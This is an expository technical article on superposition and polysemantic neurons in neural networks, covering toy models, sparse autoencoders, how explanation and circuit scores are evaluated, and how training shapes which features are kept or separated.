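# Training neural networks to keep their features separate and interpretable

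## What separate and mixed features are, and how they are measured

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The last layer produces the network's answer, such as a label for a picture or a probability for every possible next word.

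Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's activations represent. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red" or "inside a quotation". A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that some neurons match features cleanly but that this seems rare in large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Some researchers build tools to separate the features in a trained network. Others change the training so that the network keeps its features separate from the start.

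### What training asks for

Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the task loss, L_task, turns its mistakes into a single number. The gradient, computed with calculus, shows how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

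The task loss depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks with identical outputs have identical task losses, however differently they arrange their features inside. Researchers who care about the arrangement therefore add a term:

L = L_task + λ L_structure

L_structure is a chosen measure that increases as the features become more mixed, and λ sets its weight relative to the task loss. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training. As λ grows, training produces less mixed features but more errors on the task. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) summarises the losses used in its field in nearly this form, with an additional term for reconstructing the input. A designer can also impose structure without a penalty term by capping the number of active neurons, holding most weights at zero, or stopping gradients from reaching part of the network.

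### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with m neurons are a point in m-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues argue that each feature i has a direction W_i in that space, and that when features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … Each neuron is one axis of the space, and it is monosemantic when exactly one feature direction has a nonzero component along it.

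The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. This encourages features to align with the axes but does not guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis.

There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and admit that this is slightly circular. This matters because whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which properties count as features.

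### Independence, monosemanticity and small circuits

Features may be called "separate" if the dimensions of a layer are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. They may also be called separate if the neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one feature, or if each behaviour has a small circuit (the set of neurons and connections that carries it out) that shares little with other circuits. Even a layer of two neurons can have one of these properties without another.

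Suppose the inputs are pictures of a disc that varies in brightness u and size v, each measured as a deviation from the average, with variance 1 and jointly following the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Leave out the nonlinearity. In a tidy code, one neuron outputs u and the other outputs v. In a mixed code, the neurons output

p = (u + v)/√2 and q = (v − u)/√2,

which is the tidy code turned by 45 degrees. The mixed code loses nothing, since the next layer can recover brightness as (p − q)/√2 and size as (p + q)/√2. But both of its neurons are polysemantic.

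If brightness and size are unrelated, p and q are statistically independent, just as u and v are, so testing for independence cannot distinguish the two codes. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for generative models. A normal distribution of independent factors looks the same after any rotation, so the data alone cannot identify the version that keeps the factors separate.

If larger discs tend to be brighter, the tidy neurons stay monosemantic but are no longer independent. The covariance of p and q is (Var v − Var u)/2, which is still zero, so the mixed neurons remain independent. A penalty that rewarded independence would therefore push this network from the tidy code towards the mixed one. Correlated factors are not unusual. Wang and colleagues give the example of a swinging pendulum, where the position of the lamp and the angle of the pendulum together determine the length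 of the shadow.

Suppose the network must output the sum u + v and the difference v − u. The mixed code needs only one neuron for each output, so the two circuits share nothing, whereas the tidy code needs both neurons for both outputs. If the sum and the difference are this network's features, as one could argue, then brightness and size, the things a person would naturally name, are not.

### More features than dimensions

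A rotation separates the features in the mixed code because there are as many neurons as features. Older research on disentangled representations, in which each underlying factor has its own dimension or subspace, mostly assumes that there are enough dimensions. One of its standard datasets, Shape3D, contains images of simple scenes with exactly six factors: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of wall and floor, and the viewing angle. A representation with ten dimensions has more than enough to give each factor its own.

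Elhage and colleagues propose that when many rare features matter collectively, though none matters much alone, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. They call this superposition, and it helps when few features are active at once. If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, there is superposition when WᵀW has no inverse. In one of their toy networks, five features had to share two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, training arranged the five directions as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. Because a plane has only two axes, no rotation can give each of the five directions its own axis.

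To find such directions in a finished network, researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes a strength for each candidate feature,

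fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

and then rebuilds the vector as ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Here eᵢ is a learned pattern that detects feature i, dᵢ is the direction that stands for it, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖,

where the left-hand term punishes poor reconstruction and the right-hand term, with weight α, punishes the use of many features at once. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any token (a word or piece of a word). Its reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may leave a good deal undescribed, and about 65% of its features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

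### Scores for descriptions

A large network has too many neurons for people to inspect by hand, so *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 reads five text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a description of the neuron. A model then predicts the neuron's activations on text from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2, but noted that GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by humans.

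A neuron with a second, weaker feature can still get a high score and seem monosemantic, because the description is based on the neuron's strongest activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested the descriptions of the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself had rated best explained. As predictions of when a neuron fires, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so about a third of the predicted firings did not happen, and the descriptions missed half of those that did. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons played a causal role in the concepts described.

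The test items can also contain clues to the right answer. In fuzzing, a variant that takes less compute, a language model sees text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public library of features. Passages had an average of 3.6 marks when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the description, where chance is 0.5. That rule depended on information about how many marks the inactive passages have, but a rule without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Descriptions do provide information when the test is fair. On text cut at random points, one scorer's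 predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right description and at 0.013 when it had a shuffled one. Chen's results undermine the absolute values of the published scores but leave open whether the rankings are wrong.

Rankings can also be unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. For the correlation score on a small language model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The ten best features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. A modest rise in such a score after a change in training is therefore weak evidence that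 the change helped, unless both networks were evaluated several times with the same pipeline.

### Counting circuits

Circuit size looks more objective. The experimenter keeps a candidate circuit, freezes every other neuron at its average activation (mean ablation) and checks whether the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the standard pair of tests. With m standing for performance on the behaviour,

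faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every unit is frozen. A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness uses the same fraction with the circuit frozen and the rest running, and there a perfect circuit scores 0. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, search for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss on each of 20 simple programming tasks, and average the number of connections. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and found that some neurons in their circuits were not monosemantic on the full training data. These are real cases of the neuron p above.

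The measured size of a circuit depends heavily on what is counted. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted 70% of the weights of an image classifier and retrained it. Its circuits then had about a third as many weights as the original's but slightly more nodes, 15.8% of the total against 15.0%. Circuits can also be small without any special training. Arora and colleagues kept the weights of an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged and analyzed neurons inside a layer instead of the layer's output. This made the circuits for matching verbs to subjects about a hundred times smaller. With a better way of ranking neurons, about 200 of them gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

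Worse, the search can produce a circuit that the intact network does not use. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) applied the method of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues to a nonsense task, in which the network must continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. In another circuit, one node picked out questions, but it did not do so in the intact network. Part of the cause is layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Removing most nodes shrinks the total signal, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can then do work that many did before.

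### Scores against known factors

Disentanglement scores compare dimensions with a list of true factors. One of the many that Wang and colleagues describe is the mutual information gap. For each factor, it measures how much more information the most informative dimension carries than the second most informative. A large average gap means that each factor is encoded mainly in one dimension. The mixed code for discs with unrelated brightness and size correctly scores zero, because p and q are equally informative about brightness.

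A score that checks whether each factor has one clear best-matching dimension can be high even when a single dimension holds two factors. DCI avoids this by measuring separately whether each dimension captures one factor and whether each factor is captured by one dimension. An earlier score, based on a small classifier, could reach 100% with one of the factors still entangled. The larger limitation is that these scores all need a list of the factors, which Shape3D includes but ordinary text does not.

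### Intervening on a feature

To test whether the network uses a feature, an experimenter sets an activation to a chosen value, or adds some amount of the feature's direction, and watches the output. Templeton and colleagues require that a feature's concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match.

This kind of test gives the best available evidence of causation, but it is easy to read too much into the result. Raising p in the mixed code makes the disc register as both brighter and larger, so an experimenter who checks only brightness will report success and miss the change in size. Even if changing the activation has the expected effect, the network may store the same information elsewhere. The forced values may also be ones that never occur in normal use, a concern Arora and colleagues raise about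 setting activations to zero.

### Explaining a network or training an explainable one

Post-hoc interpretability applies these tools to a network trained for the task alone. It works on the most capable models and does not reduce their performance, but it often describes an approximation of the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reproduces activations imperfectly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce the model's behaviour while misrepresenting how the model computes it, by replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations.

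The alternative is to build the explanation into the network. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a method as intrinsic if the interpretable parts are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. One example is a concept bottleneck, which routes predictions through a layer of human-named concepts. Intrinsic methods require extra labels, reduce accuracy or add the expense of training a new model. They also don't remove the need for post-hoc tools. Drori's misleading circuits came from networks trained for interpretability, and the fault was in the search done after training.

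## Why fitting a task packs features together

In ordinary training, the arrangement of a network's features depends on what lowers the task loss, and partly on chance. Nobody can trace how this happens in a large language model, because nobody has a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by creating artificial data from features they chose and training a network only to store those features and read them back.

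### The toy model

An input x is a list of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The network compresses the list to m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ in which the network stores feature i. The transpose Wᵀ reads the features back out, and b holds one adjustable constant, or bias, for each output. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ. If the feature directions were all perpendicular and of length 1, WᵀW would leave x unchanged and the network would make no errors, but this is impossible when there are fewer dimensions than features.

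Elhage and colleagues control two properties of the features. Sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is absent from an input. A feature that is present has a random strength between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Importance, Iᵢ, is the weight that errors on feature i carry in the loss:

L = average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Features in real data are also sparse and differ in importance. Few passages of text mention Martin Luther King, and a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds depends more on floppy ears than on most other features.

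Without the ReLU, the loss would have roughly the form

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the right-hand sum runs over all pairs of different features. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The right-hand sum is interference, the error that one feature causes in the readout of another. In this linear network it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions, so training keeps the m most important ones and ignores the rest.

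The ReLU removes some of the interference. When feature i is present alone at strength 1, the error it causes in output j is Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². With a bias of zero, this error is zero whenever the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ is negative. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps, but it weakens the true signals. Features that point away from each other can therefore share dimensions without interfering, as long as they are not present together.

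### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other. (This p is a probability and has nothing to do with the neuron p in the disc example.)

One option is to give the whole dimension to x₁, with W = [1, 0]. The network then reproduces x₁ perfectly, and the best it can do for x₂ is to output the average, p/2. The expected loss is the variance of x₂. Since x₂² averages p/3,

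L_drop = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. If both are present, say at strengths 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6. Both outputs have this error, and both features are present with probability p², so

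L_share = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Sharing gives the lower loss when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| p | Loss from dropping one feature | Loss from sharing the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Dropping a feature causes an error nearly every time that feature appears, so for rare features the loss is roughly proportional to p. Sharing causes an error only when both features appear, so the loss is proportional to p². At p = 0.01, the loss from sharing is about a hundred times lower. This advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, the weights [1, −1] give a loss of 2(p/3 − p²/4) even with the best biases, which is twice the loss from dropping a feature at every value of p.

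The exact threshold depends on the set-up. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same example with features that are either on or off. The loss is then 2p² from sharing and p from dropping a feature, so the threshold is p = 1/2. This assumes the network outputs 0 for the dropped feature. If it outputs the feature's average instead, the loss from dropping it is p(1 − p) and the threshold falls to 1/3.

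In their version, a ReLU readout of the shared dimension accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 89% at p = 0.1. The best linear readout accounts for 50%, no matter how rare the features are. Researchers often test whether a layer contains a feature by fitting a linear readout, called a linear probe, to its activations. Such a probe could do badly on a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

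A third arrangement is W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. Both outputs are then the average of x₁ and x₂, so they don't distinguish the two features at all. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as L_drop. Shi and colleagues mention a "confused feature" regime of this kind, which Tom McGrath calculated for a toy model without biases in a comment published with the original study. Without a bias, the network cannot output the average of a missing feature, so dropping one gives a loss of p/3 and is never the best of the three arrangements. Opposite directions give the lowest loss when p is below 0.57, and averaging the features does when p is above it.

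### Importance and correlation

Suppose x₂ is less important than x₁, with an importance I below 1. Dropping x₂ gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), while sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, because errors on x₁ still count in full. Sharing now gives the lower loss only when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 when x₂ is a tenth as important as x₁.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks with two features and one dimension at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. As these varied, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, storing it opposite the other one, and giving it the dimension to itself. Larger networks behaved similarly. With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, networks stored only the five most important features, in perpendicular directions. As the features became sparser, the less important ones were the first to overlap, in opposite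 pairs, and eventually every feature overlapped with others. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near one half over a wide range of sparsity because so many features formed opposite pairs.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how loss functions encourage mixing in a different toy model, whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. In this model, important features get a full dimension, unimportant ones get none, and some in between may share. Sharing occurs only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values, so sparse features tend to have high kurtosis. The features in the worked example have a kurtosis above 3 when p is below about 0.41. Rarity encourages sharing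 in both models, but they differ in how rare the features must be.

The examples so far assume that features occur independently. Elhage and colleagues found that features which never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions, where they don't interfere with each other. Features which always occur together tend to become perpendicular. If there are too few dimensions for that, they lie side by side, and with even fewer dimensions the network stores only their sum, (a + b)/√2, and loses the difference. This is the same mixed neuron as in the disc example, but here it results from a shortage of dimensions.

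### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored, and here the evidence for packing is less clear-cut. Elhage and colleagues did find that a small network shared neurons among features when they trained it to output the absolute value of each input with fewer hidden neurons than inputs. Shi and colleagues describe later experiments on a similar task, in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features.

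Braun and colleagues (2025) found that their network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, and took this as a sign that features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the experiment's design had added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Using a target without the mixture, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that training with squared errors produced exactly the solution without sharing, which handles half the features and ignores the rest. When they penalised a higher power of the error, which weights a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, the network spread its errors evenly. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features.

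Squared error leads a network to mix its features when it only has to store them, but it did not do so in this computation. Whether a network with fewer neurons than features mixes them therefore depends on the loss and on what the network has to do with the features.

### Mixing with neurons to spare

Features can share neurons because a layer has too few neurons to go around. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this sharing can also arise by accident, even when there are plenty of neurons for every feature. They call this accidental sharing incidental polysemanticity. If they are right, making a layer wider won't necessarily make its neurons monosemantic.

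The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* uses a network much like the toy model above, with a ReLU on the outputs but no biases. The network has at least as many hidden neurons m as features n, and each training input contains exactly one feature. The loss includes a penalty, with weight λ, on the sum of the absolute values of the activations. One perfect solution gives each feature its own neuron. Putting two features on one neuron with opposite signs works equally well, because the ReLU removes the interference and the two features never appear in the same input.

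Chance decides which solution the network reaches. The weights start at small random values, so each feature begins with slight connections to every neuron. Leaving out interference and constant factors, the weight from feature i to neuron k then changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ.

The left-hand term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and those below it shrink to zero. This threshold rises as Wᵢ approaches length 1, until only one weight is left, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

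With n features and m neurons, two given features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them stops being represented by that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features don't interfere, so both can stay on the neuron and make it polysemantic. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the pairs that share a neuron have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m).

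Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this estimate. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest layer and still gives four in the widest, which has 16 neurons for every feature. Collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. For 10,000 features that would mean 100 million neurons in one layer, so widening the layer is an impractical way to prevent this kind of mixing.

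The penalty in this experiment is the kind of structural constraint that designers use to concentrate each feature in a few neurons. It does so here, but it sometimes puts two features in the same neuron. Limiting how many neurons can fire also carries this risk. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect without such a penalty.

The obvious weakness is that no two features ever appear together in the training data. In the discussion below the preliminary report, one reader predicted that most of the mixing would vanish if features sometimes co-occurred. The researchers agreed that the result is sensitive to this, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice. In the worked example, two independent features on one neuron add p²/3 to the loss, or 0.00003 when each is present 1% of the time, so the pressure to separate them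 during training would be very weak.

Because the accident happens early, it might be fixable without changing the architecture. The report only proposes a method, which is to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train further, in the hope that each copy ends up with one of the features.

### Equal losses, different neurons

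Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found more direct evidence that the task loss does not always determine how features are arranged among neurons. They took 512 features, with about eight present in each input, and compressed them at random into 64 numbers. A network with one hidden layer had to recover all 512 features from those numbers. They then presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature produced more than 99.9% of its total response across all of them.

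Networks with 1,024 neurons that differed only in learning rate (the size of the steps in gradient descent) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the last four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Jermyn and colleagues suspect, without much confidence, that no path of equal loss connects these solutions. If so, a network that has settled into a solution where neurons respond to many features will not drift out of it.

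They noticed that the monosemantic neurons had negative biases. Such a neuron fires only when its input is fairly strong, so faint interference from other features doesn't activate it. They therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neuron fired, so there was no gradient to learn from, and they let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched this decay off for the second half of training so that it would not distort the final solution. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about as many monosemantic neurons as the best network trained with a penalty on activations, and a lower task loss.

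The effect of the change on the loss depended on the width of the layer. With 16 to 128 neurons it made no visible difference. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse than ordinary ones. They did better when the layer had more than 512 neurons, which was more than the number of features. This fits the worked example. A network with a neuron for every feature has less to gain from sharing neurons between features, so a different starting point is enough to push it towards keeping them separate.

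Extra neurons require more computation, however. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but the loss rose considerably. Even their most monosemantic networks kept a band of 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of inputs, which together computed a rough linear copy of the input. When about twice as many features as inputs were present at once, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. On a harder task, computing absolute values, the negative starting bias worked reliably only with a higher learning rate or a slower decay, although the more monosemantic networks had lower losses on that task.

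### Superposition and the speed of training

The comparisons so far have been between finished networks, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied how quickly the loss falls during training. Their data have 1,024 features, and feature i appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−a), so a larger a makes rare features rarer. The network has to multiply feature i by i^(−b), which makes later features matter less.

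Without superposition, each feature has its own dimension. The network learns the frequent features first and the rare ones much later, and Chen and colleagues derive that the loss after training time t is proportional to t^(−c), where

c = (a + 2b − 1)/a.

With superposition, a fixed random matrix first compresses the features into fewer dimensions, for example 512. Each dimension then mixes frequent and rare features, so the network learns all of them at similar rates. In the middle of training, c was near 1 for every a, b and degree of compression tested.

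The headline result of learning "up to tenfold" faster refers to a tenfold larger exponent, c. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the formula gives c ≈ 0.09 without superposition, compared with about 1 under superposition. Halving the loss requires doubling the training time at c = 1 and increasing it about 2,000-fold at c = 0.09. But at b = 0.5, the other end of the tested range, the formula gives c = 1 whatever a is, so superposition has no advantage in the exponent.

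The advantage is also temporary. The compressed network eventually stops improving because it has too few dimensions to get every feature right, while the uncompressed network's loss continues towards zero. The two networks also differ in more than superposition. Only the compressed one has a ReLU and biases, and Chen and colleagues report that the exponent near 1 appears only with them. They could not explain why it has that value. Since the random matrix is fixed, the experiment measures how fast a network learns once its features overlap. It cannot show that training makes features overlap because overlap speeds up learning.

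### Evidence from language models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models to real networks. The best evidence of a link between the two comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They first adjusted the amount of superposition in a toy model through weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks all weights slightly. With strong decay, the network stored only the most frequent features. With weak decay, or a reversed version that pushes the feature vectors towards length 1, it stored nearly all the features, with overlaps between them.

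At the same width, the networks with more superposition had lower losses, and they also gained more from extra width. Under strong superposition, the loss was inversely proportional to the width m over a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width halved the loss. With little superposition, and frequencies proportional to i^(−a) as before, the loss ideally falls as m^(−(a − 1)). At a = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%.

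Liu and colleagues then examined the output heads of four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output head is the final matrix, which turns a model's activations into a score for each token. Treating every token as a feature, they found that the models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions, and that the average squared overlap between tokens falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on width also fell as a power of m, with an exponent of −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's −1.

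This evidence is suggestive but limited. A model cannot represent more than 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions without overlaps unless it ignores most of them. Randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so that average alone does not show that training arranged them better than chance. The wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the output head, while most interpretability research is about the layers before it.

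The amount of mixing seems to vary across those layers. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) in which early layers represented many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to single high-level features. Some apparent mixing may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs behind a neuron's several "concepts" may all contain the same word. For example, a neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks might only be detecting the word "bank". Measurement may also hide mixing. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a real neuron, so a neuron that seems to have one clear meaning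 may not have one.

Nobody has yet measured how much of the mixing in a trained language model comes from a shortage of dimensions, how much from accidents of initialisation, and how much from features that are merely rotated away from the neurons. Preventing each kind of mixing requires a different remedy. Rotated features only need a training incentive that aligns them with the neurons, and a better initialisation might prevent accidental collisions. But where a network has more useful features than neurons, as language models very probably do, keeping them separate means leaving some out or widening the network. Liu and colleagues instead suggest, based on their results, that developers encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones.

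## Which features a task keeps, discards or separates

A network can keep two features separate only if it represents both. Training strengthens some features and weakens others, depending on the task, how hard each feature is to compute, and the order in which the network learns them. Under certain conditions, training also separates features without labels.

### What happens to irrelevant features

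Even an untrained network carries much information about its input, because random weights scramble an image without erasing it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured what training then adds and removes. They made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the three properties. The other two were unrelated to the answer. Each network chose among seven classes, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Before and after training, they froze the network and fitted linear probes to its upper layers to measure how accurately they could predict each property from the activations.

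In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature for probes to identify, followed by shape and then texture. A probe on one of AlexNet's upper layers identified colour perfectly. In a second dataset, small copies of one letter form the outline of a larger letter. Before the network was trained, probes on the same layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

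Training made the target property easier to read wherever there was room for improvement. The other properties became harder to read than before training, though probe accuracy stayed above chance. The networks therefore partly suppressed features they could have ignored. Some of the drop may reflect a change in how the network stores these features, since a linear probe can miss a feature that is still stored in superposition.

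Training can also suppress a feature that would help. When colour and shape always went together, so that either one gave the right answer, the networks favoured colour. Shape became harder to read from some layers of AlexNet than it was before training. When shape and texture went together, the networks favoured shape. In both cases, the networks favoured the feature that had been easier to read before training.

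A network may even rely on an easy feature when a harder one predicts the label better. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 held an easy feature that a single linear layer could compute. The last 16 held a hard feature based on exclusive-or (whether digits differ), which no weighted sum can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. A five-layer network still relied mainly on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. The network was trained on only 256 examples, so more data might have changed the result.

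Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Even when the feature was useless, though, probes could read one of its input digits with about 80% accuracy. The feature was missing because the network had never combined the inputs to build it, although it had kept at least some of the information needed to do so.

### Learned equally well, represented unequally

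Two features that a network computes equally well can take up very different amounts of its activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to report two unrelated features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. After training, the network reported both perfectly on new inputs.

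The researchers then used linear regression to predict the activations of the last hidden layer from the value of each feature. The share of the variance that a feature explains measures how strongly the layer represents it. The easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was getting better at the hard feature.

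Networks also learn the easy feature first, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, so they counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant digits. The gap disappeared when they used this broader measure and the networks learned the hard feature first. Learning order and the variety of ways to compute a hard feature therefore seem to explain most of the bias.

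Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. These tendencies appeared in several kinds of network, but some combinations of architecture, task and training method weakened or reversed them.

Looking for features by looking for variance can miss features that explain little of it. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance, they saw two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. A sparse autoencoder could have similar trouble, because leaving out a feature that explains little variance barely worsens its reconstruction, even if the network's answers depend heavily on that feature.

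### Features lost in pretraining

Developers often pretrain a network on a broad mixture of data and then adapt it to a narrower task. This works only if pretraining leaves the network with the features that the narrower task needs. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that pretraining often leaves some of these features out. Once a network has features that predict the answer reasonably well, another feature may reduce the loss too little for training to keep it. They call this an information saturation bottleneck.

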